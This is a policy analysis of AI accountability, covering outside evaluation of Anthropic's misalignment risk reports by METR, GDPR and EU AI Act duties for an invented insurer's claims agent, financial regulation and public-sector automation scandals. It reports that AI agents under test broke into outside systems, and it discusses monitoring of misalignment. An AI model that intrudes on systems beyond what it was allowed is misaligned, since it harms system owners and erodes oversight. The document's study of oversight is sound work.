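Outside checks on AI companies depend heavily on access. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, there had been a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR gave its view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

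The October review was fairly brief, and the reviewers based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In March, by contrast, METR (2026) had obtained answers to more than two dozen questions for a review of an earlier report. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

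METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

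METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This was a useful result, since a simple pass or fail would have hidden the disagreement. Still, METR had little power and couldn't require Anthropic to improve its monitoring.

Anthropic has since provided more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six researchers received company laptops and office space. Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

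METR had seen more evidence than before, so its opinion deserved more weight, but outsiders had to take more of it on trust. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

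### Who pays and appoints the checker

That trust depends partly on METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

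Despite those ties, METR has disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February report. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that works by invitation has to consider whether the company will invite it back.

Payment creates a more direct conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an arrangement from September in which the consulting firm Accenture will test Anthropic's models from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but didn't yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code,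 so an unfavourable assessment could put its fee and its relationship with an important supplier at risk.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body. They suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They also cite NASA, which has a separate team with its own managers and budget check its most safety-critical software. At the invented insurer, the risk committee should appoint the person who reviews the daily sample and set their pay. If the head of claims made those decisions, the reviewer would be reporting on the person who decides whether they keep their job.

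An independent checker is of limited use without a standard to check against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established standards, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what counts as good evidence. Cotra proposes making more of that evidence public so that other researchers can dispute it. The insurer is in a better position because people have long measured fraud and wrongful refusals.

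Governments have begun to ask for outside auditors. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced dates for commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, says each company promised to appoint an outside auditor and set up an internal team to check its models' safety by 31 December. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce internal controls, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board will "aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance.

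Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies will choose their own auditors, and Reuters' report of the commitments doesn't mention any power to delay or stop a release. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor had not yet examined a model.

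Legal powers wouldn't guarantee a better result. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years. The regulator had used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

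## How data protection law and the EU AI Act compare

A regulator with strong powers still needs something to inspect, and that depends on what the law made a company do before anything went wrong. Five questions help to compare laws on this point:

1. Does the law name a particular person or body who must answer, before anything happens?
2. Does the duty depend on the result, on the care somebody took, or on whether they followed a procedure?
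3. What must somebody record at the time?
4. Who inspects, and when?
5. What follows if the record is missing?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving. The AI Act governs AI systems whether or not they use personal data. The invented insurer has only British customers, so it must follow the UK version of the GDPR. If it opened a branch in Dublin and used the claims agent there, it would also have to follow both EU laws.

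### Showing compliance before anyone complains

The GDPR holds the "controller" accountable, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The insurer is the controller for its claims, but the law doesn't require it to name an individual who will answer for the agent. Some companies must appoint a data protection officer, who advises and monitors but isn't personally responsible for compliance. The head of claims is accountable for the agent only under the insurer's own mandate.

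The insurer can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing software that will make its own decisions about data is itself a decision about how to use data, so the controller is responsible for what the software does. Regulators have taken the same view. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, partly because the chatbot included personal data in its answers without a legal basis. When the Dutch tax authority blamed a poorly understood model in its benefits scandal, the Dutch regulator rejected the argument.

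A controller must comply with the GDPR's principles, such as fairness and accuracy, and be able to show that it does. On paper, whether it has met this duty depends on the result. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators soften the duty in practice, because their enforcement policies favour companies that follow official guidance and because even good controls can only reduce risks. They call this standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. They infer it from published policies and don't count how often regulators have excused a careful company.

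The most useful record is the data protection impact assessment, which a company must complete before using data in ways that are likely to put people at high risk. These uses include extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with serious effects. The assessment must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. It therefore preserves the company's reasoning from before the company knew any results. But the GDPR doesn't require a log of individual decisions, so the insurer could have an excellent assessment and no record of why the agent refused a particular roof claim.

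Regulators can demand the assessment but don't normally see it in advance. A company must consult them before starting only if its own assessment finds a high risk that it can't reduce, so a company that underestimates the risk needn't consult them. In October 2023, the UK regulator issued a preliminary notice against Snap over its assessment for My AI, a chatbot in the Snapchat app, without having to show that the chatbot had harmed anybody. The regulator closed the case in May 2024, after Snap wrote a fuller assessment, but by then the chatbot had been available for over a year.

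A missing assessment can cost a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice as high for failing to demonstrate compliance with the principles. But a missing record doesn't necessarily invalidate what the company did. In *UZ v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), an asylum seeker argued that a German office had used personal data unlawfully because its register of data processing was incomplete. The EU's Court of Justice held that a gap in the register did not by itself make the use unlawful. Under *Chenery*, by contrast, a court can set aside an American agency's order if the agency's recorded reasons don't support it.

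### Decisions that no person makes

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. These duties concern procedure, so whether an organisation has complied does not depend on whether its decision was correct.

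In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the German credit agency SCHUFA would not tell the applicant how it weighted the data behind the score because it regarded the weighting as a trade secret. Before the ruling, lenders and agencies could avoid the rule because the agency could say that it only supplied a score, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score worked. The rule now reaches the company that does know. If an outside firm sold fraud scores to the invented insurer, and a high score nearly always led to a refusal, that firm would have to comply too.

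*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, but not to hand over a complex formula. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

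The "actually applied" requirement is hard to meet with an AI agent, because the reasons it writes may not describe how it reached its decision. The insurer could instead rerun the roof claim with a different repair estimate and tell the family what changed. Doing so requires the claim's inputs and the version of the model that decided it, so the ruling gives companies a legal reason to keep both for each claim, although the GDPR doesn't mention either.

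Britain loosened the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions took effect in February 2026. A company can now make significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds, provided it tells people about them and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law therefore relies less on restricting these decisions in advance and more on letting people challenge them afterwards. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so refusals that an employee approved in 1.2 seconds each would still be covered. UK courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but need not follow them, because both came after Brexit.

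The old, stricter rules still apply in Britain to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health information. It is hard to keep an agent that reads whatever customers send from using such data. If a policyholder claiming for a burst pipe mentions her father's oxygen machine in a letter, and the agent takes that into account, the stricter rules may apply to the decision on her claim.

### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

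Most of the AI Act's duties on accountability do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the start dates, mostly from the amended *Article 113*:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Obey the bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for new bans on sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented |
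| Support staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Document general-purpose models, and control the risks of the most powerful | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging, human oversight, deployers' duties and impact assessments for high-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 December 2027 |
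| The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

National authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up their authority.

Some systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. If a company puts a system into service before the start date, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could launch a system for private use in November 2027, change little, and avoid the duties for years. That would be harder with an agent whose provider replaces the model every few weeks, if regulators regard a new model as a significant change.

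### The postponed duties

The claims agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. Suppose instead that the invented Dublin branch wanted an agent to price life insurance. From December 2027, the two EU laws would give these answers:

| Question | GDPR | AI Act |
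|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The insurer, as controller | The provider and the insurer, which must assign trained people with authority to oversee the agent |
| Result, care or procedure? | Result on paper, due diligence in practice; procedure for automated decisions | Mostly care and procedure |
| What record? | Impact assessment before use; no set log of decisions | Impact assessment before use; automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
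| Who inspects? | The data protection authority, usually after a complaint or other warning | The provider checks its own system before sale; a national authority receives the insurer's impact assessment and can investigate later |
| If the record is missing? | A fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The laws differ most over human involvement. Under the AI Act, the provider must design the agent so that overseers can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Overseers don't have to approve each decision, so a supervisor who watches totals and can halt the agent might be enough. That supervisor doesn't change how Article 22 of the GDPR applies, because they took no part in deciding any particular customer's premium.

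The Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A log of life insurance prices could therefore be contemporaneous, in Solozobov's terms, without letting an outsider evaluate the decisions. The provider's technical documentation must explain the system's main design choices, which would supply some of the missing information, but it would not explain a limit that the insurer chose.

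The regulation of July 2026 also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and many of the systems their developers build on them. For those systems, EU officials can now enter business premises, question staff, and order a company to retain documents, although such an order can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates.

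### Whether the duties fit an agent

Reed and colleagues find that most of a deployer's duties under the Act require care, such as choosing competent overseers. They regard one duty as absolute: suspending a system when there is reason to think it may pose a risk.

They also distinguish "goal autonomy", which stays with the user, from "solution autonomy", which an agent has because it chooses its own means. Solution autonomy is hard to reconcile with a deployer's duty to follow the provider's instructions for use, because no manual can describe every route an agent might take. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer of the underlying model can't supply the missing guidance either, because it can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

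Their main criticism is that detailed procedures encourage box-ticking. A regulator can confirm that a company ran a test without judging whether the test could have caught anything. A list drawn up in advance will also burden some harmless uses and miss some harmful ones. For example, a wrongly refused home insurance claim can leave a family with a £4,000 bill, but the Act won't require a log of the refusal.

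The criticism is fair, but an inspector can check compliance with procedural duties before anybody discovers the frauds, and Reed and colleagues underrate this advantage.

A duty of care also needs a standard. Judges can put themselves in a claims handler's position and ask what they would have done, but they can't do this with an AI agent. Reed and colleagues suggest that, until better measures exist, an AI system should have to perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. The insurer could test this by giving the same false claims to its agent and its employees. Even if the two performed equally well on average, the agent might miss the same altered photograph 40 times in one day, whereas 42 employees probably would not all miss it.

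### What the regulators have said about agents

British regulators say that companies remain responsible for their agents under existing law. On 8 October 2026, Richard Nevinson of the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator (still known as the ICO), said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents, and had not found anyone in breach. The ICO also acknowledged that current ways of training models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and said it was raising this with the government.

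In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, the consultant Heaton (2026) tells businesses that responsibility lies mostly with them rather than with the company that built the tool. It may be harder to identify the responsible business. SCL's *When AI Acts* notes that separate organisations may supply an agent's model, tools and data, which complicates identifying the controller.

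The ICO also works with the regulators for competition, financial services and communications through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, introduces a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. An agent that filed a claim for a policyholder would be a personal agent, but the insurer's agent would not. In November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect from firms that bring personal agents to market.

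The insurer would find more direct advice in a paper the four regulators published in March. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) summarises its main points, including auditable records, clear thresholds for deferring to people, and human involvement that is more than rubber-stamping. These points resemble the invented insurer's mandate but don't settle how much the insurer must record. The ICO took evidence on agents until 20 November to help it write guidance and a statutory code. That month, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

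The EU's first major dispute over agents may involve developers. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because agents under test at both companies had broken into outside systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) had already reported that the Commission was asking how the companies contain and test their models. It added that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes these tests from the AI Act.

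The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they intended closed tests, and that "real-world conditions" means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. The Commission could reply that, under the Act's preamble, developers of the most powerful models should control risks throughout a model's life. The exemption also wouldn't cover tests of a model that was already on the market.

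If the lawyers are right, the AI Act is weakest during testing before release, and agents have already caused real intrusions at that stage. The GDPR has no general exemption for such testing, so it would still apply to any personal data an agent took from an outside system.

### The claims agent under both laws

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a roof claim from a family in Dublin. To rely on the contract exception, the insurer must show that the decision had to be automated. European regulators accept that large volumes can make routine human involvement impractical, but the insurer could have employed people to settle its claims, so its case for necessity looks weak. Having employees decide the refusals would be safer. At ten minutes each, 100 refusals a day would take about 17 hours, or the work of two or three people. These employees would have to reach their own decisions, not just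 confirm the agent's.

A family in Manchester has slightly less protection. The insurer doesn't have to show that automation was necessary, but it must tell the family about the automated decision and let a person reconsider it. In both cities, the impact assessment should already have considered wrongful refusals, and a regulator could ask to see it. The AI Act adds little for the Dublin family. Staff must have had support in learning about AI, and if the agent talked to the family directly, it had to be clear to them that it was an AI system.

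Neither law does much about the 40 fraudulent payments. The insurer lost its own money, and the payments harmed nobody whom data protection law is meant to protect, unless the fraudsters used real customers' identities. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover home insurance claims. Any duty to prevent the loss has to come from the insurer's own mandate or from the rules for financial companies.

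## How rules for banks, self-driving vehicles and public bodies compare

British financial rules do cover the 40 fraudulent payments. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, requires insurers to maintain controls against financial crime and to handle claims promptly and fairly. Some managers are also personally accountable for how well the firm meets these requirements, whereas data protection law holds only the company accountable.

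The laws on self-driving vehicles and on government decisions also assign duties before anything goes wrong. The five questions about data protection law and the AI Act also apply to them: who is accountable, what the duty depends on, what must be recorded, who inspects, and what happens if the record is missing.

### A named manager and reasonable steps

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to discipline senior bankers because banks had spread decisions across so many committees that nobody could establish who had been in charge. The FCA and PRA's *Consultation Paper FCA CP14/13/PRA CP14/14* proposed a new framework to make it easier to hold individuals to account. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.) The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime has covered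 banks since March 2016 and insurers since December 2018.

A senior manager needs the regulators' approval before starting the job. The firm's application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person will be in charge of, and the firm must update it after any significant change. Larger firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so a regulator can look for gaps before anything goes wrong.

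Under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator can penalise a senior manager if it can show three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which it did so.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this requirement in 2016 before it took effect. The FCA's guidance compares the manager with a competent person in the same role at the time. This should exclude hindsight, although the drawbridge experiment suggests that doing so is difficult in practice.

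The 40 payments wouldn't prove that the invented insurer had broken a rule, because good controls still miss some frauds. But the regulator could act against the careless insurer even after a lucky year, because it tested nothing and its controls were inadequate before the agent paid any claims. In this respect the duty of responsibility is broader than Kiener's strict answerability, which begins only when somebody has suffered harm.

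The manager who answers to the FCA might not be the head of claims. The regime has no separate role for AI, so the duty falls on the senior manager in charge of the activity that uses the agent. If the head of claims reports to a chief operating officer, the statement of responsibilities probably puts the agent under the chief operating officer, while the insurer's mandate names the head of claims. The insurer should make the two documents agree before any investigation.

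### How often the regulators have used it

In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new platform run by a sister company, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on the sister company's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough.

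The PRA applied one of the regime's conduct rules, which has its own reasonable-steps test, rather than the statutory duty of responsibility. The case is still a good guide to what a regulator might ask about an AI agent. If the provider told the invented insurer that its photograph check worked, and the responsible manager never asked how the provider knew, that manager would be in much the same position as Abarca.

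Fines against senior managers have been rare. The first came in 2018, when the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The small number could mean that managers now take more care, or that regulators find these cases hard to prove, and it isn't possible to tell which from the fines alone. The process can also be slow and the penalties uneven. Abarca was fined five years after the failure, and his bank's fine was about 600 times as large as his.

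### What Parliament and the Mills Review said about AI

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) criticised the regulators for taking a "wait and see" approach and not doing enough about the risks. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on what senior managers should do to assure themselves about AI.

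Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the “wait and see” description and replied that existing rules already apply to AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Bank also said in its reply that it is working on simulations of how trading agents at different firms might all move the same way and make a crisis worse. Existing rules handle this problem less well because a named manager at each firm can't see it happening, just as no single bank in the lending simulation could have seen a gap spread over 20 banks.

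The FCA's own study of AI, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, appeared in July. As TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains, the Mills Review describes five roles for a person working with AI:

- **Operator:** the person uses AI as a tool.
- **Collaborator:** the person and the AI plan and act together.
- **Consultant:** the AI compares options and recommends one, with guidance from the person.
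- **Approver:** the AI prepares an action and the person authorises it.
- **Observer:** the AI acts continuously within agreed limits while the person monitors it.

The hypothetical shift supervisor is an observer. The Review found that the Senior Managers regime works well for the first three roles. For the last two, it found a possible gap between what an AI system does and the regulator's ability to identify "a de facto responsible party".

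Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator needs to establish who was in charge of the activity, which the firm stated when it filed the statement of responsibilities. The regulator doesn't need to trace a payment back to somebody's decision. It seems harder to decide what counts as a reasonable step when the manager can't read 2,000 decisions a day. Reed and colleagues argue that financial regulation assumes managers can foresee and control risks, and that autonomous AI weakens both abilities. A manager can still test the agent, set its limit from an estimate of yearly losses, and check that somebody can stop it, but nobody has yet settled how much of this is enough.

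The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. They cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

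In November, the FCA added a page on agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even if another company supplies the system. Firms must understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. The hypothetical insurer therefore can't shift responsibility to its provider, but it doesn't know whether testing the agent on several thousand old claims would satisfy the FCA.

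The regime is also changing. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets out the government's and regulators' shared aim of halving the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability robust. Whether they can do both depends on what they cut. Requiring fewer approvals for routine appointments would do little harm to accountability, but making statements of responsibilities vaguer would remove the part of the regime that matters most for an AI agent.

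### Testing the model before relying on it

American bank regulators approached the problem through the software. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, on "model risk", the risk of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues note that new guidance, SR 26-2, has superseded it but keeps the principle that a bank must manage risk across interacting models as well as in each one. Much writing about AI in finance still treats SR 11-7 as current.

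The 2011 text asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have models validated by people who had not built them. Validators were to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor whether the model was working as intended, and compare its predictions with what later happened. The documentation had to be detailed enough for somebody unfamiliar with the model to understand its assumptions and limits. Such documentation is close to what Solozobov means by governance evidence.

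Its most useful idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are informed and objective enough to find a model's faults and influential enough to get them fixed. A bank with skilled validators would still fail this test if the sales department always overruled them. Rosenbacke and colleagues set much the same requirement when they ask who can say no.

Suppose the invented insurer's validators predicted that the agent would let through five frauds a day. If they learned that it had let through 40 on one Friday, they would know that either the prediction was wrong or the fraudsters had changed their methods, and both call for a new test. But this comparison needs the investigator's results, which took three weeks. The insurer can finish only the first part of validation, an examination of the design, before the agent pays anybody.

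The American guidance and the similar principles that the Bank of England issued for banks in 2023 would not bind a British insurer, but the insurer could still adopt them. They would suit the agent's fraud score, a number the insurer can compare with later facts, better than the agent's reading of a three-page letter.

### Who answers for a car with no driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns duties more precisely than the financial rules do. It applies in Great Britain to vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without a person watching the road. Reed and colleagues liken part of it to a driving test for vehicles. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver.

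Three parties share the duties:

- **The authorised self-driving entity** is the company, often the manufacturer or software developer, that answers for whether the vehicle continues to meet the legal standard.
- **The user-in-charge** is a person in the vehicle who could take over the controls but is not driving while the self-driving feature is on.
- **The licensed operator** runs journeys that have no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi service, and must detect problems and respond to them.

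Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway when it hits a stationary lorry. The user-in-charge, who was reading a newspaper, has not committed a driving offence. The self-driving entity must explain the failure to the regulator. If the car had asked the user-in-charge to take over and they had not done so within the permitted time, they would have become legally responsible for the driving again. The user-in-charge remains responsible throughout for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car had been an empty robotaxi that stopped across a railway line, the operator would have to explain why nobody noticed.

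For driving offences, the Act protects the person Elish worried about, as well as the passenger whom people partly blamed in the experiments by Awad and colleagues. It also doesn't require the user to take over instantly. International technical rules for one kind of motorway system require the car to wait at least ten seconds after signalling the user to take over before it begins to stop. The hypothetical shift supervisor has no such protection, and no alarm marks the moment when responsibility passes to them.

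Compensation is handled separately. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in a sensor, a software update or the operator's control room.

The 2024 Act lets the government decide what data companies must collect and share, so the details depend on regulations and the conditions of each authorisation. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose report led to the Act, had recommended keeping data for 39 months because an injured person normally has three years to sue. International rules already require some vehicles to record when the system switched on or off, when it asked the user to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records show who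 was in charge at the moment of a crash, but they wouldn't explain why the software failed to see a lorry.

A company must also nominate an individual to answer for the safety information it gives the government. Withholding or falsifying that information can be a crime. Regulators can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation. Separate inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, as is done for air accidents.

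Most of this has yet to take effect. In 2025, ministers moved the start of a permit scheme for small driverless passenger services up to spring 2026, and said the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027. Nobody can yet say how well the division of responsibility works in practice. A car is also an easier case than an AI claims agent, because a crash is hard to miss and the rules of the road existed long before the software.

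### Canada's assessment before use

When a government department uses an automated system, the people affected usually can't switch to another provider. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026), Santoro, a professor of management, argues that checking the system's output comes too late. He uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to visible results when the important choices were made earlier, in the system's objectives and data. He wants governments to settle those choices before use and to make suppliers prove, as a condition of winning the contract, that their systems follow them. His article is an opinion piece based on an imaginary city, but Canada has been trying something similar since 2019.

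Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make, or help to make, administrative decisions about people. The senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system starts, and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire. Some questions measure risk, such as whether the decision is reversible, and others measure what the department has done to reduce it. The score puts the system in one of four levels:

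| Score | Level | May the system decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | I | Yes |
| 26–50% | II | Yes |
| 51–75% | III | No, a person must make the final decision |
| 76–100% | IV | No, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

The Treasury Board is the committee of ministers that manages the government's administration. Systems above level I also need a review by outside or independent experts.

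If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the questionnaire takes 15% off the system's risk score. For example, a score of 58% would put a system for deciding benefit claims in level III, but the deduction lowers the score to about 49%, so the system can refuse claims without a person making the decision. A department that has reduced the risk deserves some credit, but it fills in the questionnaire itself, and a few generous answers could remove the requirement for a human decision.

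The evidence on compliance is limited and not very encouraging. In 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tested. By then, the government had published 18 assessments. Not all of the tools required one, since many don't make decisions about people and the Directive exempted older systems. Still, the published assessments covered only a small part of what the government was doing.

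The Directive doesn't impose fines, but the Treasury Board can press a department to comply. A court can overturn an unfair decision only if the person affected brings a case.

### Two schemes whose reasons went missing

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of welfare benefits. It compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared every fortnight when they claimed. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

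A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming benefits, then lose the job and live on benefits for the other half. The system would spread the year's income of A$26,000 evenly, counting A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when the student earned nothing. The result would wrongly show that the student had claimed too much. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year, while the automated scheme started about 20,000 a week at its peak.

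In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that amount. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

The Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging would probably be unlawful without a new statute. The proposal that ministers approved the next year omitted the advice and stated that no new law was needed. In 2018, an outside law firm also concluded that the scheme was unlawful, and officials left its advice in draft.

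The records existed but did not reach the people who had to decide, and a log of every debt notice would not have changed that. An accountability architecture would have helped only if it had required someone to attach the legal advice to the proposal and allowed someone else to refuse a proposal without it.

It was also unclear who owned the scheme, because one department ran it and another was responsible for the law behind it. This made it easier for officials in each to treat its legality as the other's concern. From 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The government carried on and did not file an appeal, which would have produced a public ruling. The tribunal could cancel individual debts but could not stop the government from raising more. In 2024, an official investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their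 code of conduct 97 times. Those who had left the service could no longer face its penalties.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013, a model gave applications a risk score, and those with the highest scores went to an employee for checking. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the employee was given no reason for the score. The model also treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk.

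That employee was a human in the loop only in the weakest sense, because they could check a file for errors but not question whether it deserved suspicion.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The courts had for years upheld the rule that a family could lose its entire benefit over a small mistake. One ministry was responsible for the benefit law and another for carrying it out. The government resigned in January 2021. Officials then thought that about 26,000 parents had suffered, and more than 40,000 have since been recognised as victims.

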